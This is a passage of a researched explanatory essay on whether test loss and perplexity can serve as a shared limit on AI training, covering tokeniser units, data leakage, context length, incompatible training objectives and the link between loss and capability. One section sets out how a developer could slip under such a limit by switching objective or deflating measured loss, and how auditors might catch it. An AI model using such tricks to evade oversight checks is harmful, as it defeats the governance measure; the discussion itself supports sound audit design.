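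Davidmanheim (2026) raised an objection on this basis the day Pachocki made his proposal. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, posted on LessWrong, he pointed out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Their perplexity per token is therefore lower, so a naive comparison would put them much closer to any fixed limit, and OpenAI's suggested measure would constrain its main competitor first. Boaz Barak and two others replied that Pachocki's post had made no specific proposal and that adjusting for tokens was not hard. Davidmanheim accepted that the wording allowed for an adjustment, but said that people who want a common rule in good faith should not leave others to explain why it needs adjusting.

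Token counts support the factual part of the objection. Playcode's *The Same TypeScript Costs 73% More Tokens on Claude Than GPT* compares tokenisers to compare prices, since customers pay by the token. Playcode, which sells a website-building tool, counted the tokens in 16 samples with OpenAI's and Anthropic's own tokenisers. A 2,888-character file in TypeScript, a programming language, came to 681 tokens for OpenAI's models and 1,178 for Anthropic's newest ones. If a model from each company had a total loss of 400 nats on that file, OpenAI's would score 0.59 nats per token and Anthropic's 0.34.

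The replies were also right that the adjustment is simple, as long as someone knows the token count for the text. The conversion factor depends on the type of text and the version of the tokeniser. Playcode found a ratio of 1.73 between the two companies on TypeScript but only about 1.4 on English prose. Anthropic had also changed its own tokeniser between versions 4.6 and 4.8 of its Opus model. The newer tokeniser produced 31% more tokens for the TypeScript file, 15% more for a web page and 39% more for a long set of instructions. On the TypeScript file, an uncorrected curve of loss per token would fall by about a quarter when the tokeniser changed, even if the model had not improved.

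OpenAI made a similar change. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the cl100k tokeniser, with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and GPT-4o moved to o200k, with about 200,000. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, passes on the concern that OpenAI's published curve may not correct for this. The error would probably run in the opposite direction to Anthropic's. A larger vocabulary tends to cut text into fewer, longer tokens, which raises the loss per token, so an uncorrected curve would understate the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. The effect depends on how differently the two tokenisers treat code, and could be small. Mowshowitz thinks the figures are useful even if they are not comparable between companies, because the path within one family of models matters most at first, but a change of tokeniser within the family undermines that use too.

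Mistakes over units also occur in routine work. The GPT-2 paper reported perplexity per word on WikiText-2, a test set of Wikipedia articles. Skeptric notes that a popular guide from the software company Hugging Face computes perplexity per token, so its figure does not match the published one. On the unicorn passage, the same GPT-2 loss gives a perplexity of about 18 per token and about 45 per word.

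Bits per byte removes most of the problem, because the number of bytes in a text doesn't depend on the model. Ivanov normalised log-perplexity in a similar way to put models with different tokenisers on one scale. Magnusson and colleagues call such normalisation a partial solution and prefer to give every model the same vocabulary. One reason is that a model can usually produce the same string from several token sequences, such as "unic" and "orns" or single letters for "unicorns", but the test counts only the probability of the standard tokenisation. This makes the measured loss slightly too high, by an amount that differs between tokenisers. Researchers who train their own models, as the Paloma team did, can use a common vocabulary, but no one can impose it on finished models from competing companies.

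Some newer models do not use tokens. Cartesia's *From Tokens to Bytes I* describes one, called an H-Net, which reads raw bytes and learns how to group them. The H-Net used a tenth of the computing power and data to match an openly released model with 3 billion weights. Its loss is naturally measured per byte, and a limit expressed per token would not apply to this model.

### No leakage from training data

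Loss improves in small steps, so even a small overlap between the training and test text can spoil a comparison if a model has memorised it. Suppose a model's true loss is 0.80 nats per token, but 3% of the test tokens come from passages it has memorised, on which its loss is zero. Its measured loss is then 0.776. According to Cotra and Denain, OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, so this overlap would look like about a year of progress.

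Magnusson and colleagues controlled for leakage by searching the training data for every paragraph of the test data and removing every training document that contained an exact match. They ignored paragraphs of fewer than 13 words or symbols, which often match by chance. They also gave up on filtering code, because it consists largely of short lines that many programs repeat. Filtering is therefore difficult for OpenAI's test set, which is entirely code. Keeping the test files private prevents other people from training on them, but it does not guarantee that they are unlike the training files. Private files also cannot serve as a common test, because no other laboratory can run its models on them.

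An outsider cannot filter the training data of a finished model, so Ivanov collected only text that appeared after the knowledge cutoff (the date at which training data ends) of every model in the study. This works only for models whose developers disclose their cutoffs accurately, and only for a while, since later models may train on the same pages. For copyright reasons, Ivanov did not publish the text with the code. Other researchers can request it or collect it again, but a new collection may differ from the original, and test losses should be compared on the same held-out text.

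### The same context length

Predictions improve as the model sees more of a document. In the unicorn passage, GPT-2 gave "unic" a probability of 0.04% on its first appearance and 31% on its second, after reading that the story was about unicorns. The loss on that token fell from 11.4 bits to 1.7. If the tester had scored each sentence separately, the loss on the second "unic" would have been nearly as high as on the first.

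Every model has a maximum input length, and a tester must cut longer documents into pieces. Suppose a model's loss averages 3.0 nats per token on the first 100 tokens of any piece and 2.0 on the rest. Its average loss on a 10,000-token document is then 2.2 with pieces of 500 tokens and 2.02 with pieces of 5,000. A model that accepts longer inputs will therefore have a lower test loss on long documents if the tester lets each model use its full length.

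Whether it is unfair to give one model more context than the other depends on the claim being tested. To find out which model predicts better from the same evidence, a tester has to give both the same amount of context. To find out how well each model handles whole books, the tester should let each use all the context it can and report the context length along with the loss, because the loss depends on both the model's ability to predict and the amount of text it can use.

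How the tester arranges the documents matters for the same reason. Some evaluations fill the model's input by joining many documents end to end, so that one document follows another unrelated to it. Paloma scores each document separately and splits long ones into non-overlapping pieces. Magnusson and colleagues recommend using a single implementation for every model, but a tester can do that only with direct access to the models. HELM, an earlier Stanford benchmark, includes language-modelling tests that rely on companies' own interfaces, and those results may stop being reproducible when a company changes or withdraws its interface.

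## Why test loss cannot compare models trained with different objectives

Two models tested on the same text, with the same unit and context length, can still have losses that mean different things if they were trained with different objectives, as GPT-3, BERT and CLIP were. Bommasani and colleagues accept perplexity on LAMBADA, a set of passages whose last word the model has to predict, as a way to evaluate GPT-3. But they write that this approach "lacks generality" because it can't readily be used to compare models trained with "different incompatible objectives".

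### The argument

A test loss is a model's average error on one prediction problem. Models trained with different objectives solve different problems, each with its own lowest possible loss and often its own scale. A gap between their test losses therefore reflects differences between the problems as well as any difference between the models.

For objectives that score predictions by log probability, the mixture is easy to write down. Let model $m$ learn problem $A$ and model $n$ learn problem $B$. Each loss is a floor $H$ plus the model's own error, the divergence $D$:

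$$L_A(m) - L_B(n) = (H_A - H_B) + \left(D_A(m) - D_B(n)\right)$$

The gap between two models' test losses includes the difference between the lowest losses achievable on their prediction problems. That difference is zero if both models are tested on the same problem and the same text. If the problems differ, it remains in the comparison, and nobody knows its size on ordinary text.

This arithmetic rules out comparing the raw losses, but it may still be possible to convert them to a common scale first. Bommasani and colleagues wrote only that models trained with different objectives cannot be "readily" compared, and they did not list which objectives are incompatible. Whether this conversion is possible depends on the pair of objectives.

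### What each objective asks for

GPT models are trained on next-token prediction, which means predicting each token from the text before it. BERT's training objective masks about 15% of the tokens, and the model predicts them from the text on both sides. This is usually easier. In "The capital of France is Paris", a next-token model has to predict "France" from "The capital of", which could be followed by any country. A masked model also sees "Paris", which nearly determines the answer.

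Google trained T5 by span corruption, which replaces stretches of several tokens with one marker each and has the model write out the missing stretches. When filling in a stretch, the model sees the surrounding text and the tokens it has already written, so its task is somewhere between GPT's and BERT's. The answer also includes the markers, so the average loss covers some tokens that were never part of the text.

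Most diffusion language models use masked diffusion. Training hides a random share of the tokens, from almost none to all of them, and the model learns to restore them. The model generates text by starting with every position hidden and filling the positions in over a series of steps. Its loss is low when few tokens are hidden and high when most are, so the average loss depends on how much weight the developer gives each level of hiding.

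CLIP is trained to match images with captions, not to predict text. For each image in a batch, it assigns a probability to every caption in the batch. The loss is the negative log probability of the correct caption, and the same calculation is done from captions to images. A model that assigns equal probability to all $N$ candidates has a loss of $\ln N$, which is 5.5 nats for 256 candidates and 8.3 for 4,096. A loss of 5.0 is therefore only slightly better than chance with 256 candidates but much better than chance with 4,096. The loss also depends on which captions are in the batch, since the caption for a photograph of a dog is harder to pick when all the other captions also describe dogs.

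Joint-embedding prediction, which researchers use mainly for images and video, hides part of the input and trains the model to predict its own internal representation of that part. The error is the distance between the predicted and actual representations, which are both lists of numbers. If the model halves all the numbers in both lists, the squared distance falls to a quarter of its previous value even though the model has learned nothing new. The model could also reach an error of zero by giving every input the same representation, so developers have to build in safeguards against that.

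Reinforcement learning trains a model to increase a reward instead of reducing a loss. The scoring program defines the reward's scale, and an average reward of 0.8 on easy exercises may reflect less skill than 0.3 on hard ones. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning stage, so the loss curves from OpenAI and Anthropic leave this objective out.

### A source with two bits

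A small example shows how large a gap in test loss the prediction problem alone can create. Suppose a source produces texts of two symbols, each 0 or 1. The first symbol is a fair coin toss, and the second matches the first with probability 0.9.

A perfect next-token model can only give the first symbol a probability of 0.5, which costs 1 bit. For the second it gives 0.9 to a repeat and 0.1 to a change, and its expected loss is

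$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

A perfect left-to-right model has an average loss of 0.73 bits per symbol. A perfect masked model predicts each symbol from the other with 90% accuracy, so its loss is 0.47 bits per symbol. Both models capture the source perfectly, yet the masked model's loss is more than a third lower.

The masked model can even be a poor one and still come out ahead. A model that wrongly believes the symbols agree only 70% of the time scores as follows:

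| Loss in bits per symbol | Next-token problem | Masked problem |
|---|---|---|
| Model that puts agreement at 90% (correct) | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Model that puts agreement at 70% | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Loss due to the mistake | 0.08 | 0.17 |

The mistaken masked model has a loss of 0.64, lower than that of the perfect next-token model. Subtracting each problem's floor does not make the losses comparable either. In this example, as the bottom row shows, the same error adds twice as much loss on the masked problem, because that problem uses the link between the symbols twice and the next-token problem uses it once.

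### The same test with a realistic grammar

Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Transparency at the Source*, did something similar with a source that resembles English. They derived a probabilistic grammar, a set of about 2.5 million weighted rules for building sentences, from 500,000 parsed sentences in a collection of books. They then trained small language models on 7.5 million new sentences generated from the grammar. Because they had the grammar, they could calculate the lowest perplexity any model could reach on each problem.

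| | Lowest possible perplexity | Best model | Its perplexity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked prediction | 63.9 | DeBERTa | 71.1 | 1.11 |
| Next-token prediction | 183.1 | GPT-2 design | 192.8 | 1.05 |

The GPT-2 model, which predicts the next token, came closer to its lowest possible perplexity than DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, even though DeBERTa's perplexity was far lower. Jumelet and Zuidema call the ratio between a model's perplexity and the lowest possible value relative perplexity. The GPT-2 model's log probabilities also matched the grammar's more closely, accounting for 97.0% of the variation against 93.0% for DeBERTa.

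The floor of 183.1 is somewhat uncertain because the calculation was so slow that it covered a sample of only 1,100 token probabilities. Relative perplexity also has the weakness shown in the bottom row of the two-bit table. The model that put agreement at 70% has a relative perplexity of 1.06 on the next-token problem and 1.12 on the masked one, even though the same false belief causes both. The ratios in the grammar experiment follow almost the same pattern, so they are weak evidence that the next-token model had learned more. Its closer match to the grammar's probabilities is somewhat better evidence, but it also comes from comparing answers to different questions.

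Nobody can calculate the ratio of a model's perplexity to the lowest possible perplexity for real text, because that minimum is unknown. When Jumelet and Zuidema trained the same two designs on the original book sentences, DeBERTa had a perplexity of 41.1 and GPT-2 had 115.0, but without the minimum for each, nobody could tell which model was closer to its best possible score.

### Scoring every model on one problem

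Testers can score every model on one problem, such as assigning a probability to a whole text, instead of using each model's own objective. Next-token models already assign such probabilities, and researchers have worked out substitutes for other models.

#### Masked models

The substitute for masked models is the pseudo-log-likelihood. The tester hides the first token, records the log probability the model gives it, restores it, hides the second, and so on through the text:

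$$\text{PLL}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{T} \ln p(x_i \mid x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $x_{\setminus i}$ means every token except the one at position $i$. *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019) proposed turning this sum, the pseudo-log-likelihood, into a "pseudo-perplexity" for intrinsic evaluation of masked models. It also showed that using the sum to choose among candidate sentences from a speech recogniser or translation program worked as well as or better than using the scores of large left-to-right models such as GPT-2.

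A score can rank sentences well and still be on a different scale from a probability. For the two-bit source, a perfect masked model gives the texts 00 and 11 a pseudo-probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 each, and gives 01 and 10 only 0.01 each. These four values add up to 1.64, whereas real probabilities add up to 1. The resulting pseudo-perplexity corresponds to 0.47 bits per symbol, but the source contains 0.73, and no compression program could average less than that. Comparing a pseudo-perplexity with GPT-2's perplexity is therefore the same mistake as comparing test losses from different objectives.

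Two testers could also report different pseudo-perplexities for the same masked model on the same text, because there is more than one way to calculate the score. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, found that the original method inflates the scores of words missing from the model's vocabulary. The tokeniser splits such a word into pieces, and the model can see the other pieces when it guesses one. If "unicorns" becomes "unic" and "orns", then "orns" gives away most of the answer for "unic". Kauf and Ivanova proposed hiding the later pieces of the word along with the target, which worked better than both the original method and hiding the whole word. The choice of method changed results even on BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs that differ in a single point of grammar.

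A more faithful way to get a real probability from a model that fills in blanks is to have it predict the symbols in order. On the two-bit source, the tester hides both symbols and has the model predict the first, then reveals it and has the model predict the second. A perfect model now loses 1 bit on the first symbol and 0.47 bits on the second, the same as the next-token model. But BERT was trained with about 85% of the text visible, so it was never trained to make predictions from only the opening of a document.

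#### Diffusion models

Masked diffusion models do practise this, because their training covers every level of hiding. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, give the training loss. In the common version, where each token is hidden with probability $t$ and $t$ runs evenly from 0 to 1, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = \int_0^1 \frac{1}{t}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i \text{ hidden}} -\log p(x_i \mid \text{visible tokens})\right] dt$$

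The factor $1/t$ compensates for the larger number of hidden tokens at high levels. On the two-bit source, both symbols are hidden with probability $t^2$, and a perfect model then loses 2 bits. Exactly one is hidden with probability $2t(1-t)$, and the model loses 0.47 bits. Dividing by $t$ and adding up over all levels gives

$$\int_0^1 \left[2t + 2(1-t)(0.47)\right] dt = 1 + 0.47 = 1.47$$

That is 0.73 bits per symbol, exactly the next-token figure. Without the factor $1/t$, the same perfect predictions would score 0.41. With the right weights, masked diffusion and next-token prediction have the same minimum loss, and their losses are much less incompatible than those of GPT and BERT.

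The losses are still not fully comparable, because for an imperfect model the diffusion formula gives only an upper limit on the loss. A diffusion model can fill in a text in many orders, and an imperfect one gives the text a different probability for each. For example, a model might assign a two-token text a probability of 0.5 when it fills in the left token first and 0.1 when it starts on the right. If it picks the order at random, the true probability of the text is the average, 0.3, and the true loss is 1.74 bits. The diffusion formula instead averages the two losses, 1 bit and 3.32 bits, and gives 2.16 bits. A text of ten tokens has more than 3.6 million orders, so a tester cannot easily calculate the true loss by trying them all.

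*Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) states that the exact probability of held-out text is intractable for both main kinds of diffusion model, meaning it would take too much computation to calculate. For the kind that turns tokens into lists of numbers and works on those, the tester would have to add up the probabilities of every path by which the model could have arrived at the text.

A tester can narrow the gap by sampling. *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) describes an estimator for a model of this second kind that draws several samples, averages their probabilities and then takes the logarithm. For the two orders above, averaging the probabilities first gives 1.74 bits, while averaging the losses gives 2.16. The estimate still tends to be too high with only a few samples, and it improves as the tester draws more. The reported perplexity of a diffusion model therefore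 depends partly on how much computation the tester used, so a reader needs to know the number of samples as well as the score.

An upper limit on a model's loss can show that it predicts better than another model, but not that it predicts worse. If a next-token model has a loss of 2.0 nats and the diffusion model's upper limit is 1.9, the diffusion model is the better predictor, since its true loss is at most 1.9. If the upper limit is 2.1, the diffusion model's true loss could be above or below 2.0, so we can't tell which model is better.

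#### Measured results

Experiments from 2025 used such comparisons, with mixed results. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) compares 100 diffusion models with 100 autoregressive ones (another name for next-token models), trained with varying amounts of data and numbers of passes over it. Where data was scarce, the diffusion models reached a lower validation loss (the loss on held-out text, tracked during training) and did better on downstream tasks. Because a diffusion model's loss is an upper limit on its negative log-likelihood, a lower value than the autoregressive model's still favours the diffusion model. The agreement with downstream results suggests that comparison across these two objectives can work.

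Ni and colleagues were more cautious about the same kind of comparison. They list as a limitation of their study that perplexity is "not directly comparable", because diffusion training optimises a bound, and they relied on benchmarks instead. They trained pairs of diffusion and autoregressive models, each with 1 billion weights, on the same text. After training on 1 billion tokens repeated 480 times, the diffusion model scored 56% on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a description, and 33% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. The autoregressive model scored 41% and 29%. With plenty of fresh data, the autoregressive models still did better.

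They also found that lower validation loss did not always come with higher benchmark scores. When they trained on web text of low, medium and high quality, benchmark scores rose with quality for both kinds of model, but the medium-quality run had the lowest validation loss. In another experiment, they trained an autoregressive model on the same 1.5 billion tokens 64 times. Its validation loss began to rise, the usual sign that a model is memorising its training text, but its benchmark scores kept improving.

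Ni and colleagues attribute this to how multiple-choice tests work. The model picks the option with the lowest loss, so the losses matter only relative to each other. If the loss on the right answer rises from 2.0 to 2.5 and the loss on a wrong one rises from 2.2 to 3.5, the model has become worse at predicting both but better at telling them apart. In their measurements, the losses on right and wrong options both rose and the gap between them widened. They suspect that repeating the data makes the model overconfident on some stretches of text, which raises the loss but has little effect on which answer it picks.

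Most of this evidence comes from autoregressive models. Ni and colleagues trained diffusion models for up to 1,000 passes over the data and found that their validation loss also eventually rises, but that benchmark scores typically decline much later. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) shows a similar delay for an autoregressive model, whose validation loss started to rise at about 10,000 training steps and whose downstream scores started to fall at about 30,000. The diffusion model's loss fell throughout.

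This delay would be a problem even if the two models' losses could be converted perfectly to a common scale. Between steps 10,000 and 30,000, the gap in loss widened partly because the autoregressive model was getting worse at prediction, although it had not yet become worse at the tasks. The converted losses would therefore have exaggerated the diffusion model's lead. Models with different objectives reach this stage at different times, so the error doesn't cancel as it might between two models of the same kind.

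Some developers have avoided the conversion. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) describes models trained on a mixture of next-token prediction and masked diffusion. It evaluates them mainly by downstream performance and reports validation curves only as a supplement. Each model has one set of weights but a separate loss for each objective, so a difference between its two losses cannot be a difference between models.

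### Problems that favour one kind of model

Even when scores can be converted to a common problem, someone has to choose that problem, and models trained on it have an advantage. Testing BERT on left-to-right prediction mostly shows that it wasn't trained to do this. A next-token model can be tested on filling in blanks more fairly than it might seem, at least in principle. It can try every token in the vocabulary, calculate the probability of the whole text each time, and divide each result by the total. On the two-bit source, this gives a perfect next-token model the same score as the masked model, 0.47. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each blank requires 50,000 calculations, so a test that would take an hour with one calculation per blank would take more than five years.

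Sometimes no amount of computation can turn a masked model's predictions for blanks into a probability for a whole text. For example, a masked model of the two-bit source could easily learn to give a 90% chance of a match when predicting the second symbol from the first, but 60% when predicting the first from the second, because it learns each kind of prediction from separate examples. No source could produce both figures, so the model's predictions do not define a probability for the text 00, although its pseudo-log-likelihood can still be computed.

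CLIP's scores show which of several captions best fits an image, but not how likely a caption is apart from the image. Joint-embedding models predict representations without assigning them probabilities. Neither type of model can generate text or images without another model, so methods based on sampling fail as well.

*Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) proposes the best of these sampling methods, BrierLM, which works for models that generate text without giving probabilities. It is based on a score that the meteorologist Brier introduced in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. If a model gives three possible continuations probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the first is correct, the score is (1 − 0.6)² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 0.26. A tester can estimate the score without the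 probabilities by counting how often two samples from the model match each other and how often a sample matches the real text. Like log loss, it is a strictly proper score, so a model gets the best expected result only if its probabilities are the true ones.

BrierLM would put many text generators, including some diffusion models, on one scale. It still tests how well a model continues text, so models trained to do that will tend to do well. It also penalises mistakes differently from log loss, because the Brier score never exceeds 2 and log loss has no upper limit. Two valid common scales could therefore rank the same models differently.

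The problem also partly affects next-token models. *Are Some Words Worth More than Others?* (2020) argues that, when evaluated by perplexity, two such models with different tokenisers perform "fundamentally different and numerically incomparable tasks". Measuring loss per byte corrects most of the tokeniser problem, but no similar correction exists for CLIP.

### Changing the objective under a shared limit

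From 2021 this argument mattered mainly to researchers comparing different kinds of models, until Pachocki's proposal of November 2026 made it a practical question. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) considered a simple version of the proposal, in which companies agree not to train models below a certain perplexity for at least some months. They asked what would happen if a company started training for an objective other than next-token prediction, such as masked prediction or multi-token prediction, where the model predicts several tokens at once.

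On the two-bit source, a perfect multi-token model predicts both symbols before seeing either, so it loses 1 bit on each. Three models with complete knowledge of the source would report raw losses of 1.00 for multi-token prediction, 0.73 for next-token prediction and 0.47 for masked prediction. If a rule prohibited losses below 0.6, only the masked model would break it. A company could choose its objective in order to pass, and a company that changed objective for ordinary technical reasons would be suspected of doing the same.

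Larsen and colleagues think the difficulty of comparing companies is manageable, because a reasonable third party could make a shared dataset for testing all of them. A shared dataset fixes the text but not the task the model performs on it, so the rule would also have to specify the task, presumably next-token prediction. Multi-token models would cause little trouble as long as they also predict the next token, because the tester could record only the loss on that prediction. A masked model would need one of the conversions above, all of which have faults.

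A limit of this kind, which forbids a loss below a set value, is harder to enforce for diffusion models because the usual formula overestimates their loss. A model with a true loss of 0.65 might be measured at 0.75 and pass a limit of 0.7. The error that makes a diffusion model look worse in a research paper would help its developer here, and an auditor would have to draw enough samples to bring the estimate down.

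Larsen and colleagues gave a cruder example of how a company could manipulate perplexity. A model could be very capable yet never write the letter Z. If it gives Z a probability of zero, its perplexity is infinite on any text containing the letter. Auditors would notice this, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler versions and admit that it may be unclear what counts as gaming. They suggest that auditors read the training algorithms and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the company has obscured.

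The same remedy could apply to a change of objective. An auditor could train a masked model on next-token prediction and then measure its loss. But the result would depend on how long and how well the auditor trained the model, so test loss would no longer have the advantage of measuring a model without adaptation. Stopping too early would also overstate the loss, which again favours the company. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal on balance, provided that a reasonable third party adjudicates, and expect that the rules could improve as problems came to light.

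### Comparison within one family

The incompatibility argument does not apply to comparisons between models with the same objective, even if they differ in size, training data and architecture. Skeptic notes that perplexity applies to next-token models of any design, though not directly to BERT or T5. The objection of Bommasani and colleagues therefore does not invalidate either of the two companies' loss curves as a record of that company's progress, as long as the company keeps the objective fixed.

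Even when two models share an objective, their test losses are comparable only if they are computed with the same settings. Two CLIP models can be compared if the tester gives both the same images and candidate captions, even if one trained with much larger batches. Two masked models need the same hidden tokens, and two diffusion models need the same weight on each noise level and the same number of samples. Matching the settings is not enough for joint-embedding models, because each model produces its own target, and a lower error may only mean that the target is easier to predict. To compare models across families, researchers mostly use downstream tasks instead of loss, but those results also depend on how each model was adapted.

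## Whether a lower test loss means a more capable model

When two models share an objective and a tester scores them on the same text in the same unit, the one with the lower loss is the better predictor. Pachocki's proposal also depends on the claim that the better predictor is usually the more capable model. Capability here means what people can get a model to do after adapting it, which testers measure with benchmarks of downstream tasks.

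We might expect a model with a lower test loss to be more capable because text records the results of many kinds of work. A model can give "408" a high probability after "17 × 24 =" only if it has memorised the product or can calculate it, and something similar holds for the output printed beneath code. Pachocki goes further and describes other methods of building AI as mostly ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a compressor.

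Loss and capability could still be only loosely related, because the loss is an average over every token. An ability that matters on one token in 100,000 and cuts the loss on that token from 5 nats to zero lowers the average by 0.00005 nats. OpenAI's loss fell by about 440 times that amount per year even when progress was slow. A model could therefore gain a valuable ability with no visible change in its loss, and a visible fall could come from many small improvements in predicting punctuation and variable names. Only experiments can show how closely loss and capability are related in practice.

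### Studies across many models

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared 30 openly released base models from several developers on how well they compressed recent text in three areas (general knowledge, code and mathematics) and how well they did on 12 benchmarks in the same areas. Models that compressed text better had higher average benchmark scores, and the relationship was close to linear in each area, with a correlation of about −0.95 between bits per character and score.

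A correlation of that size still leaves about 10% of the variation in scores unexplained. If the scores in such a group have a standard deviation of 15 points, a prediction from compression alone typically misses by nearly 5. That is accurate enough to tell a weak model from a strong one but not to rank two models 3 points apart. The models also differed greatly in size, and larger models tend to compress better and score higher, so the result doesn't show that every way of lowering the loss raises the scores.

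For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models of several sizes on different amounts of the same mixture of text and tested them at many points during training. Models with the same pretraining loss performed about equally well on downstream tasks, whether they had reached that loss through larger size or more training data.

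Du and colleagues also found that on some benchmarks, a model did no better than random guessing until its loss fell below a threshold, after which its score climbed. The thresholds also appeared with smoother measures, although critics had argued that such sudden jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer.

Thresholds make loss less useful for prediction than the straight line suggests. Below a threshold, lowering the loss does not raise the score, and nobody knows where the threshold for a new ability lies until some model has crossed it. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying of OpenAI's curve that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

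Developers nevertheless use loss to forecast benchmark scores, because loss changes smoothly as models grow. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), Gadre and colleagues trained 104 small and medium models, extrapolated the loss of a larger run, and converted that loss into an average error on downstream tasks. Both the extrapolation and the conversion can introduce error. Suppose that in the relevant range accuracy changes by 2 points for every 0.01 nats of loss. If the loss forecast is off by 0.02 nats, that alone puts the accuracy forecast off by 4 points. If the conversion is also off by 3 points, the total error is 7 points when the two errors are in the same direction, and typically about 5 when they are independent. Researchers reported in December 2025 that errors compound when a forecast of accuracy is derived from a forecast of loss.

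All these studies used base models, or models with very little adaptation, and fairly uniform training. Even so, loss and capability did not always improve together. Ni and colleagues, for example, found that a model's benchmark scores kept rising after its validation loss had begun to worsen.

### OpenAI's record since GPT-3.5

Pachocki's article of November 2026 gives the log-perplexity of 13 base models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5 in 2022. Cotra and Denain, with Tom Cunningham, their colleague at the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two joined straight lines to the points, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased internal model. The lines meet in February 2026 in the best fit. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast.

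Those rates mean that perplexity falls by about 2% and 14% a year. At the newer rate, OpenAI's models improve as much in less than six months as they did in the more than three years before the break.

Raschka points out that log-perplexity measures next-token prediction rather than success at tasks, and finds it fascinating how well it still correlates with the performance people perceive. The correlation is stronger in 2026 than in earlier years. Mowshowitz observes that the chart's values differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5. The models improved a great deal over those years, and Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

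OpenAI acknowledges that it has only a small amount of held-out code, and Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out. A rough calculation suggests that the part of the curve at the old rate of progress is most at risk. If the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 2 nats, an average over 10,000 independent tokens has a standard error of 0.02, about as large as a year of progress at that rate. Since every model was tested on the same code, much of this error cancels when the models are compared. But tokens in the same file aren't independent, so a sample is less informative than the same number of independent tokens would be.

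Random error of this size could obscure the order of the models from 2023 to 2025, but it is very unlikely to have produced a fall of 0.156 a year. A systematic effect, such as the growing share of code in training data, could have produced it, so the acceleration depends more on what is in the test set than on its size.

A sevenfold acceleration in loss also does not mean a sevenfold acceleration in ability. A forum post, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, compares log-loss to reaction time in people, which is related to intelligence but not proportional to it. The post likens capability indexes to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. A straight-line relationship between loss and an index, such as the one Huang and colleagues found, therefore depends partly on how people chose the two scales.

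### Equal loss and unequal scores

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, one that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The objection is to using it as the basis for a limit, and the main evidence comes from OpenAI's own models. Kaplan set OpenAI's published losses beside the models' scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI created to combine results on many benchmarks into a single number. Faisal gives these figures from the article:

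| Model | Test loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The Chinese news article *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) reports the same four scores. The losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 lie between 0.902 and 0.904, yet o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o. Epoch estimates that the best models gain about 16.6 points a year, so the difference is roughly 16 months of progress, though Anthropic's version of the index may not match Epoch's exactly. A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable.

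Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan attributes the gains to large-scale reinforcement learning, which barely changes the loss, and treats loss as a rough lower bound on what a model can do, but not as an upper bound.

The comparison is between an intrinsic measure of the base models and an extrinsic measure of the products built from them, so the two can disagree without either being wrong. The table also gives some evidence that lower loss goes with greater capability when post-training is similar. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both answer directly, without the long reasoning that o1 and o3 were trained to do, and GPT-4.5 has the lower loss and scored 10 points higher. One pair of models can't establish a rule, but the result agrees with Du and colleagues.

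Later models from Anthropic also improved on both measures. Its article includes three unreleased internal models. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by 机器之心, a Chinese outlet that covers AI, the model from November 2026 had a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. Post-training presumably improved over the same months, so these results don't show how much of the gain came from pretraining.

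### Progress at a fixed loss

Ivanov tried to separate the two contributions in the sample of 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. The sample included every reasoning model with both an ECI score and an available base model, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for the machine.

Ivanov then fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's score from two things, the log-perplexity of its base model and the date on which the finished model came out:

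$$\text{score} = a + b \times \text{log-perplexity} + c \times \text{release date}$$

The coefficient $c$ is the number of points that scores gain per year among models whose base models have the same perplexity. Its estimate was 6.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0, and the formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. Over the same period the best open models improved by 13.3 points a year in total, so progress at a fixed perplexity was 52% of the total rate, with an interval of 35% to 75%.

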